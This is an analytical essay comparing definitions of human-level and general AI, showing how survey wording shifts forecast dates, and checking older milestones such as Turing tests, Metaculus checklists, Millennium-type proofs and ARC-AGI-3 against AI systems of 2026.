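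### The two Metaculus checklists

Metaculus opened a question about "weakly general AI" in January 2020 and one about "general AI" that August. The background text of the earlier question, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), cites the 2040 median for HLMI and gives the wide spread of expert opinion as a reason for asking. But the question itself asks when a single system will pass four tests, not when HLMI will arrive. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the later question on the forecasting site Manifold, lists four harder tests.

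| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas or a comparable test | Average at least 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' question set, with at least 75% in every subject |
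| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths SAT, from images of the exam pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt |
| Games or physical work | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

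(The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve using common sense, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".)

Both questions also require a "unified" system. It should be able to explain its answer to an exam problem, for example, or describe its progress while it builds the car. This rules out a bundle of separate programs, one for each test, which is how one respondent to the 2012–13 poll had imagined HLMI. Training data for the weakly general system can include at most nine SAT exams but any amount of other mathematics.

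The earlier question describes its tests as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". That seems to overstate what a typical person can do, since one test requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which three-quarters of students don't reach. The tests for general AI only have to be possible for "at least some humans". The knowledge test requires an average of 90% across 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics, which hardly anyone could achieve. Hendrycks helped write the test's questions in 2020, but in 2025 he and his colleagues used a different standard and excluded the combined knowledge of many experts from their definition of AGI.

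The fixed tests protect both questions from some kinds of drift, because the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* will be the same in 2040, while what counts as "most professions" may change. But four tests are a very small sample of human ability. The question authors presumably chose tests that seemed to require general intelligence at the time, and a system can pass all four without the other abilities of a person who could pass them. Building one model car is also weak evidence about physical work, since a robot that does it a single time meets the condition even if it can't do other physical tasks, such as fixing a leaking pipe.

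Either question can be settled by a demonstration of all the tests or by a credible statement from the developers that a system meets the criteria. The statement has to be about those tests, so a general announcement that AGI has arrived isn't enough. If there is a dispute over the weakly general AI question, its author and two AI experts vote. Such a committee can also settle the general AI question by vote, even when there is no dispute. The answer is the date when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a committee could decide in 2029 that the answer was 2027.

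Metaculus forecasters' latest medians for these two lists are September 2027 and November 2030. The three-year gap may be due mostly to the robotics requirement or to the harder conversations and exams, but the medians alone don't show which.

### How they compare with the definitions of 2012–2016

Machines that met the 2016 survey's definition of HLMI would probably meet almost all later definitions, apart from side conditions such as being a single system or being available to buy. The 2012–13 definition is harder to rank against the later ones.

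| Later definition | Compared with HLMI in 2012–13 | Compared with HLMI in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | Can't be ordered: needs a huge economic effect, but no particular breadth | Probably looser |
| OpenAI's charter | Mostly stricter | Looser |
| The reported $100 billion test | Can't be ordered | Probably looser |
| 2026 expert panel | Stricter on level, breadth and cost; possibly looser on physical work | Looser on tasks, physical work and cost; stricter on sale |
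| DeepMind's "competent AGI" | Slightly stricter on level; possibly looser on physical work | Looser |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' 100% | Can't be ordered: tests abilities instead of jobs | Probably looser |
| Automated coder | Stricter on level, much looser on breadth | Looser |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI; powerful AI | Much stricter on level; possibly looser on physical work | Looser on physical work; possibly stricter on level |
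| Metaculus, weakly general | Mostly looser | Looser |
| Metaculus, general | Can't be ordered: harder tests, but only four of them | Looser, except that one system must pass everything |

("Possibly looser on physical work" reflects the fact that the 2012–13 respondents disagreed about whether HLMI needed a body.)

The 2016 survey is therefore a risky starting point for showing that forecasters have become more optimistic. Almost anyone who switches from its definition of HLMI to a newer definition should give an earlier date, even if their beliefs about AI haven't changed. Its date of 2061 was also the latest of the main expert surveys before 2020, tied with Walsh's, so comparisons with it show the largest shifts.

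Comparing the panel's AGI dates with the HLMI dates from the 2012–13 poll could produce an error in either direction. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to do desk work as well as a typical employee in 2029, to outperform the top tenth of professionals in 2034, and to do most manual work in 2045. They will date the panel's AGI to 2034. If they think HLMI needs a body, they will date it to about 2045. If they think software alone is enough and that desk jobs make up most professions, they will date HLMI to 2029, five years before the panel's AGI.

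## How far wording alone moves the date

A consistent forecaster can give two dates for AGI if two definitions require different machines. But survey organisers have also received very different answers to questions they meant to be about the same thing. The best evidence comes from Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers, which randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question. Random assignment makes the groups similar apart from chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the questions.

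### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues used answers from 1,714 researchers about HLMI and from 774 others about full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI requires unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL requires much the same for every occupation, that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". Grace and colleagues told both groups to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

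| Years until | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, 2016 survey | 9 | 20 |
| 50% chance, 2016 survey | 45 | 122 |
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 4 | 14 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 24 (2047) | 93 (2116) |

The 2023 forecasts put HLMI 69 years before FAOL, but by definition HLMI can't arrive first. An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of tasks, and the FAOL definition uses the word "task" for an occupation. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should therefore be able to do every job.

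The organisers saw the two questions as different ways to get the same forecast. AI Impacts explains that they asked about something like human-level AI in three ways to reduce the influence of any one wording. In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), one version of the occupation questions has the heading "HLMI via jobs". The third method was to extrapolate from each researcher's own field. If a researcher had worked in a field for ten years and thought it had covered a third of the distance to human level in that time, the field would need another 20 years at the same speed. In 2023 the median of these projections was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers only one field, and the slowest field would take longer.

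Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. One is that the FAOL group had to think about specific jobs first. They gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last and gave a date for that too. In 2016 the median for this last occupation was 100 years, according to AI Impacts. A person who has just written "100 years" for one job can hardly write "40 years" for all of them. (The median for FAOL was actually 90 years, so some people probably did give all jobs an earlier date than one of them.)

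The groups in the survey saw different definitions as well as different earlier questions, so the results don't quite support AI Impacts' conclusion that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts". A better test would be to ask some people about HLMI after the job questions and others about FAOL without them.

Another difference is that only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Fear of a war or an economic collapse might have led researchers to give FAOL a later date. Adamczewski (2024) recalculated the published forecasts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that FAOL reaches a 20% chance in 2051, by which time HLMI is above 50%. But if disruption were the only difference, researchers would have to give it at least a 60% chance of happening by 2051, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

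The preprint by Grace and colleagues also suggests that people may think of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work. The respondents' other answers count against this. The only physical task on the list that they put more than ten years away was wiring a new house, at 17 years. When they named occupations likely to be among the last automated, the most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). Most of these jobs are not physical, although surgery and nursing partly are.

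The preprint also suggests that some people estimated when the machines would be adopted, not when they would be feasible. "Full automation of labour" does sound like a change in the economy. The instruction about feasibility came before the questions on specific jobs, and in the 2022 questionnaire the definition directly above the FAOL answer boxes doesn't repeat it. But if slow adoption explained the whole 69-year gap, employers would have to keep hiring people for decades to do work that machines could do better and more cheaply. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, so slow adoption could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

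Researchers may also have taken "task" to mean something short and well specified. A head teacher's tasks include writing a timetable and interviewing applicants, but the job also involves noticing that a school is in trouble and deciding what to do. If HLMI covers only short, well-specified tasks, FAOL is harder and should come later. The 2016 medians of 40 years for HLMI and 50 for the single occupation of AI researcher fit this reading. They also fit the explanation that thinking about particular jobs makes people more cautious. These two explanations seem the most likely, and both could be true.

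People who cite the survey mostly use the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Adamczewski prefers to combine the answers to the two questions with equal weight, which gives a 50% chance by 2073.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

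As in 2016, half of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities. The second group gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, or 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI because of a mistake in 2016 that the later surveys kept for consistency. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20 years" on one form and "50%" on the other. The median answers in 2023, as Adamczewski reports them, were quite different:

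| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People asked to name the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving chose a date 20 years away. Those asked instead for the probability of HLMI by a given year put it at only 30% for 20 years away, and didn't reach 50% until 40 years.

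A vague definition can't be the whole cause, because the form of the question also changed the dates for retail sales, a job everyone understands. The median respondent who gave probabilities saw a 50% chance of automating it by 2043. Only about 15% of those who gave years put the 50% point that late. One possible reason is that asking "how many years until" implies that the event will happen, while asking for a probability lets a doubter easily answer 0%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate forecasts.

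To combine the two forms, Grace and colleagues used the probability curves they had fitted to each person's three answers. These were gamma distributions, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers control the shape of the curve and how far it stretches over time. For each person, a program chose the two numbers that made this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

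Here p₁ is the first probability the person gave, t₁ is the year that goes with it, and F(t₁) is the curve's probability for that year. The other two terms are defined the same way for the second and third answers.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent in Adamczewski's examples gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors matter little for the group forecast, which was nearly the same when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points.

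Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's curves, giving the two question forms equal weight, which produced the published 50% date of 2047 for HLMI. The average curve reaches 50% in 2040 (after 17 years) for people who gave years and in 2057 (after 34 years) for people who gave probabilities.

The 2116 date for FAOL is less reliable. Half of that group never answered a question about any year after 2073, and their median probability for 2073 was only 10%, so the year when their curves reach 50% is largely an extrapolation. The median answers from people who gave years avoid this problem. They were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, a gap of 50 years. The gap was also 50 years in 2016 (40 and 90), so 50 years is probably a better estimate of the effect than 69.

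### Forecasting what a panel will say

The question forecasters answer can also differ from the one readers of the results want answered. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its new expert panel, LEAP, about three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the "slow" one, it can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

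But the survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that this percentage is different from the chance of the scenario happening. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

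For example, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%, while the most likely share is 15%. Neither answer is the 20% that readers would want. The expected share equals the probability if the whole panel is sure to recognise the right scenario.

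Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that asking about the panel's future verdict lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. Murphy at first defended describing the results as probabilities, but agreed to add that each scenario was only the best match of the three. By early December 2025, the institute had also reworded the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The new wording can't show which question respondents thought they were answering, and at least one superforecaster who took part later said they had misread the question.

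Bouchard also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress, and that offering it as the lowest option might raise people's expectations. Murphy answered that people who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. The institute used only one version of the question, so the size of this effect is unknown.

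Bouchard cited the gap between HLMI and FAOL as evidence that wording matters, along with an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Murphy attributed this difference mainly to the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, and it is probably weak evidence about AGI dates. Murphy also thought it reasonable to dispute whether "all tasks" and "all occupations" mean the same thing.

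The institute's 2026 question on AGI, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, avoids this confusion by asking for an actual probability, although the event being forecast is still a vote.

### The written definition or a general impression?

If respondents had followed the definitions closely, they wouldn't have given "every task" a much earlier date than "every occupation". They seem to have reacted partly to what each phrase brought to mind. Machines that can do any task may sound like better versions of existing AI, whereas the end of all human jobs sounds like a much bigger change.

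The 2023 survey's questions about extinction show a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. When they asked another group about the same outcome *caused by human inability to control AI*, the median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the first's, but it describes a more vivid threat. Walsh's matching date of 2061 for a looser definition might be another example, though the respondents were different.

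But respondents do pay attention to wording when it describes something concrete. In 2023 they expected AI to replicate a good machine-learning paper in 12 years and to research and write one in 19, which is sensible because the second task is harder. Small changes in wording can also have no effect. When Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to their description of AI safety research, the priority respondents thought it deserved did not change significantly.

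Superforecasters have also given very different answers for different kinds of advanced AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, in a forecasting tournament about existential risks, they gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that was "fully substitutable for human labor" or had a comparably profound effect. They may have noticed that the second definition was more demanding, or the mention of labour may have made AGI seem more distant, as it perhaps did for FAOL.

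Respondents therefore seem to use both the definition and a general impression. The definition probably matters more when it names a specific task, such as wiring a house, than when it uses a phrase like "every task", which nobody can check item by item.

### How large a difference has to be

These effects are easier to apply as ratios than as numbers of years, since someone who expects AGI in six years is unlikely to move the date by 17 years because of the question's form. In 2023, people who gave probabilities put HLMI twice as far away as people who gave years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the expected wait two to four times as long, depending on the survey and the method of calculation.

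If one forecast answers a question about years and another answers a question about probabilities, a predicted wait up to twice as long is weak evidence that the forecasters' beliefs differ. If one question is about tasks and the other is about jobs, even a wait four times as long may come from the wording. These limits are rough because they come from one series of surveys, and the effects could be larger or smaller for other groups.

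The effect can sometimes be removed instead. The AI Futures Project's median of 2030 for HLMI is 17 years earlier than Grace and colleagues' 2047. But the AI Futures Project asked only for a year, while 2047 combines both forms of the question. The people who gave years reached 50% in 2040, so the form of the question may account for seven of the 17 years, leaving ten for the other differences between the surveys.

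A smaller difference between forecasts can be informative if it goes against the usual effect of the wording. Asking for probabilities normally produces later dates, so if a forecast made that way is still earlier than another, that suggests a real difference in belief. In 2023, the people who gave probabilities put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years in the previous year's combined forecast.

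## Older tests and criteria checked against AI systems of 2026

By late 2026, AI had met several old criteria for conversation, exams and mathematics, some decades before the forecast dates. It had not met criteria that require physical work or success at every task, and the evidence is mixed on whether it had met those for desk jobs.

| Old criterion | 50% date given at the time | Verdict, late 2026 |
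|---|---|---|
| Third-grade school exam | 2030 | Met |
| Turing test, up to 15 minutes | 2040 | Met |
| Turing test, two hours, with judges trying hard to expose the machine | None | Undecided |
| Nobel-level research | 2045 | Met in mathematics, undecided in science |
| Theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Met |
| A problem like the Millennium Prize problems | 2050 | Met |
| Wiring a new house | 2040 | Undecided |
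| Metaculus's list for "weakly general AI" | October 2025, in one earlier forecast | Not met |
| Most human professions | 2040 | Not met if manual jobs count, undecided for desk jobs alone |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061, later 2047 | Not met |
| Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | None | Not met by the leading chatbots, which have no bodies |

### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He separately predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points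 out that this prediction is the source of the 70% pass mark and five-minute limit that people often quote.

In the version of the Turing test that most researchers now treat as standard, an interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. If interrogators pick the machine half the time, they can't tell the two apart. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report 1,023 such games from 2025, played by 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each game lasted up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen told some models little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human, and told others to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. In a later experiment, 205 people played 396 games of 15 minutes.

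| System | Persona? | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 (Meta) | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | 21% | Not tested |

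With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the real people it competed against. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't simply guessing.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and got nearly the opposite result. Of 37 interrogators, 36 identified GPT-4-Turbo as a machine, taking about 14 minutes on average. They suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed other researchers' tests.

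The choice of model and its instructions probably matter more than the length of the game. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and Temtsin and colleagues told it to use formal language, which is a poor way to imitate a student. GPT-4o, a closely related model, also failed Jones and Bergen's five-minute test when it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues found that the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. Time may still matter a little. LLaMa is the only language model with results for both lengths, and among Prolific participants its rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, though that drop could be due to chance.

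Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game, with a man imitating a woman, which provides a rough pass mark for the criterion Turing actually set. Interrogators were wrong in 21 of 37 games, or 57%. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would pass by that standard, and LLaMa would narrowly fail. But 37 games are too few to estimate the pass mark to within ten percentage points, and the participants came from a different university and country.

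Whether AI systems can pass harder versions of the Turing test is still undecided. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted 15 minutes, while Metaculus requires two hours for "general AI". Their interrogators were also ordinary people who got no reward for being right. Jones and Bergen think that tests lasting an hour or more, or using expert interrogators, might be harder to pass.

Wellyanto and colleagues also made the test harder, by asking a machine to imitate a particular person. They gave a language model ten years of private messages written by one of the researchers, then had that researcher's friends and colleagues chat with both the researcher and the model. These judges picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to show that they could tell the difference. The rules also barred personal questions unrelated to a set topic, such as what someone had given the researcher for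 a birthday. Such questions would have made the machine much easier to catch.

### Why passing doesn't make a machine HLMI

Müller and Bostrom thought that HLMI would very likely be able to pass a classic Turing test, but a machine that passes isn't necessarily HLMI. Most human professions require far more than the ability to chat convincingly for five minutes, and most interrogators don't test for those other abilities. In Jones and Bergen's games, 61% of conversations included small talk, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning.

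GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and skills with and without the persona, yet it passed easily with it and failed without it. The result therefore depended heavily on the model's manner, which is little guide to how many jobs it could do. Competence can even be a disadvantage, since interrogators tended to be right when they decided that a witness was human because it *didn't* know something. Hiding knowledge of tax, for example, might help in a Turing test but would hurt an accountant's work. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports Bergen's conclusion that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

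Jones and Bergen argue that a machine that can pass the test could replace people unnoticed in the parts of jobs that consist of short conversations, but few professions consist entirely of such conversations.

### Three milestones from a 2009 conference

At a 2009 conference on AGI, Seth Baum and colleagues asked 21 participants when AI would pass a third-grade school exam, pass a Turing test, and do Nobel-level research. Müller and Bostrom report that participants gave these milestones a 50% chance by 2030, 2040 and 2045, respectively. These forecasts were too cautious, even though people who attend AGI conferences tend to be optimistic about AI.

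GPT-5 had full marks for reading, writing and mathematics on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, which covers far more than a third-grader, aged about nine, learns. According to the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), several AI systems had perfect scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by July 2026. AI passed the standard Turing test in 2025, 15 years before the date the participants gave.

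Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the Millennium Prize problems are a reasonable equivalent. There are seven, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians solved only one in the two decades after the prizes began. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The AGI Society reports that an internal OpenAI model produced the proof and that OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it.

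In mathematics, AI has met Baum and colleagues' last milestone about 19 years early. It is less clear whether AI has met it in physics, chemistry or medicine. A computer can check a proof within hours, but a discovery about a disease has to be tested in experiments, and prize committees often wait decades to judge its importance.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The Metaculus question is about when a single system will pass four tests. AI had passed three of them by February 2026, according to a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, summarised in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

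| Test | System that Mollick credited | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 | Small: the prize was for fooling half the judges, and GPT-4.5 fooled 73% of interrogators |
| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | Small |
| Maths SAT | GPT-4 | Whether fewer than ten SAT exams were in the training data |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | None | Not yet passed |

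A second obstacle is that the question requires a single model, and the middle column lists three. A newer model could surely do everything that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, but someone has to demonstrate that, or its developers have to state it credibly. The limit on SAT exams may be the most awkward condition, because companies train their models on huge amounts of web text, where old exams are easy to find. A developer might struggle to promise that the training data included no more than nine.

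*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game in which the player explores a pyramid full of traps. Recent results on *Pokémon* games give some reason to think current models could finish it. Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and that the company's Fable model completed *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. But *Pokémon* gives the player unlimited time for each move. *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps, so a language model that takes several seconds over each move may die often. Companies also have little commercial reason to attempt the game.

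On the betting page *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one person bet "no" because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. When the page opened, the Metaculus forecast for weak AGI was 18 October 2025. That date passed, and a year later the Metaculus question was still open, with a median forecast of September 2027.

The Metaculus forecasters are not sure that the system is still to come. In late October 2026, the middle half of their forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029. Since the question asks for the date of the first public description, they gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the winning system was already public. (Some of them may simply not have updated old forecasts.)

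This list is therefore not met, although its remaining gaps say little about how useful or intelligent current models are.

### Mathematics and house wiring in the researcher surveys

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem. The respondents gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, by 2050, but AI solved such a problem in three years. Their forecast for this task was the latest of the survey's 39 tasks. It was also three years later than their forecast for HLMI, although HLMI by definition covers every task.

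The survey's respondents expected AI to prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today" after 22 years. Planned Obsolescence reports that in mid-2026 AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. In January, the blog had predicted that AI would probably not write a paper good enough for a top journal that year. Several people objected that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write such a paper unaided, so the blog called its prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". The survey's milestone requires only the theorems, so AI has met it.

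The researchers also expected it to be 12 years before AI could work out the differential equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it. Astra has done something similar in unfamiliar video games, writing down the rules in its own shorthand. But rules such as "this lever shortens that bar" are much simpler than differential equations, so it is unclear whether this milestone has been met.

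Grace and colleagues asked what a leading lab could achieve within a year if it tried, so the absence of a robot electrician doesn't show that wiring a house is out of reach. The researchers they surveyed expected a robot to be able to do it by 2040, before AI could prove publishable theorems and well before it could solve a Millennium-type problem, but AI did the mathematics first.

### Desk jobs and the employment test

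In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which machines must do jobs people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the share of jobs that machines could do acceptably. Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI sets a threshold on much the same scale, requiring a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

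The best measurements concern parts of jobs. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from July, Wiblin says that the leading models complete software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours at least half the time. METR had run out of tasks hard enough to measure the models precisely, so the true figure could be higher.

According to Huxiu, Astra succeeds half the time at 12-hour tasks. An employer would want a higher success rate, but at 80% the task length falls to 70 minutes. Wiblin gives METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks with a 50% success rate, a model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. By that rule, even unlimited attempts would let it finish only about two-thirds of them.

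Wiblin adds that METR's human testers had never seen the software before. An employee who worked on it every day might need a tenth of the time, so a "12-hour task" could be little more than an hour's work for them. Most desk jobs also include messier work than well-specified programming, which is probably what AI does best, because a computer can check the results during training.

AI's record with messy work is poor. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco, fell behind with the rent, approved leave carelessly, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. Many new shops lose money, so the loss alone doesn't show the AI was worse than a typical shopkeeper, but the unpaid rent is harder to excuse. The shop also opened months before OpenAI released Astra, so an older model must have made most of these decisions. In August, Planned Obsolescence found no good evidence that AI could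 organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, and said it clearly couldn't yet organise a wedding for 100 guests. One reason to be confident about the wedding is that people would pay for this service if it worked.

Employment figures can't show whether AI systems pass Nilsson's test, because the test depends on what machines can do, and companies hire and fire for many other reasons. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, but it also cites a finding that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected.

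Whether AI can do most *desk* professions depends on what "typical human" means. If it means someone with no training in the profession, Astra probably qualifies already, since most people can't draft a contract or audit a company. If it means a typical member of the profession, the evidence from the summer of 2026 suggests that AI doesn't qualify. AI can do many of the tasks, but it isn't reliable enough to do the whole job for months without someone to catch its mistakes. If nurses, builders, cooks and cleaners are included, no AI system comes close to doing most professions.

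The strict HLMI definition of 2016 is easier to judge. It covers every task, so the wedding is enough to rule it out.

### The AGI Society's comparison and ARC-AGI-3

On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society, which organises the main academic conference on AGI, checked GPT-6 Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed, because prominent people in the industry had just said that AGI had arrived. The tests include the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. They also include ten tasks proposed by Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who regard success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

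The society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and that nobody had tried Astra on many of the proposed tests. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also pointed out that the Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable internal model, so the proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, not of Astra's abilities.

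Definitions differ on whether a single system must do every task. The 2016 version of HLMI accepts a different machine for each task, so results from several systems can be combined. The definitions used by Metaculus and by Müller and Bostrom require a single machine. Under those definitions, a proof by one model, a Turing test passed by a second and a game won by a third can't be combined to meet the criteria.

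Astra's results are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line.

The most discussed result is from ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that grew out of François Chollet's 2019 proposal to measure how efficiently a system learns. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Results depend on the "harness", the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores:

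| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| Provider adapter | Its hidden reasoning as well, with older material compressed | 99.9% | About $19,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the benchmark supports only the lower score. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the higher score may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people keep their train of thought between moves and the adapter lets Astra do the same.

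ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need far more trial and error than people even when it won. By this measure, Astra learned the games more efficiently than people, and learning efficiency is close to what Chollet wanted to test.

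ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and these games cover a narrow range of skills. They have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike a job or a scientific problem. Toby Walsh, who ran the 2017 survey of AI experts, similarly says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and how efficiently a system adapts, not the whole of human intelligence. He doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI.

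### Tests that need a body

In 1970, according to Scientific American, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Current chatbots can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, and might manage some office politics, but they can't grease a car. They also can't pass the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

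The Loebner Prize offered its gold medal for passing a version of the Turing test that required a robot body. Nobody ever won the medal, and Temtsin and colleagues know of no current technology that could.

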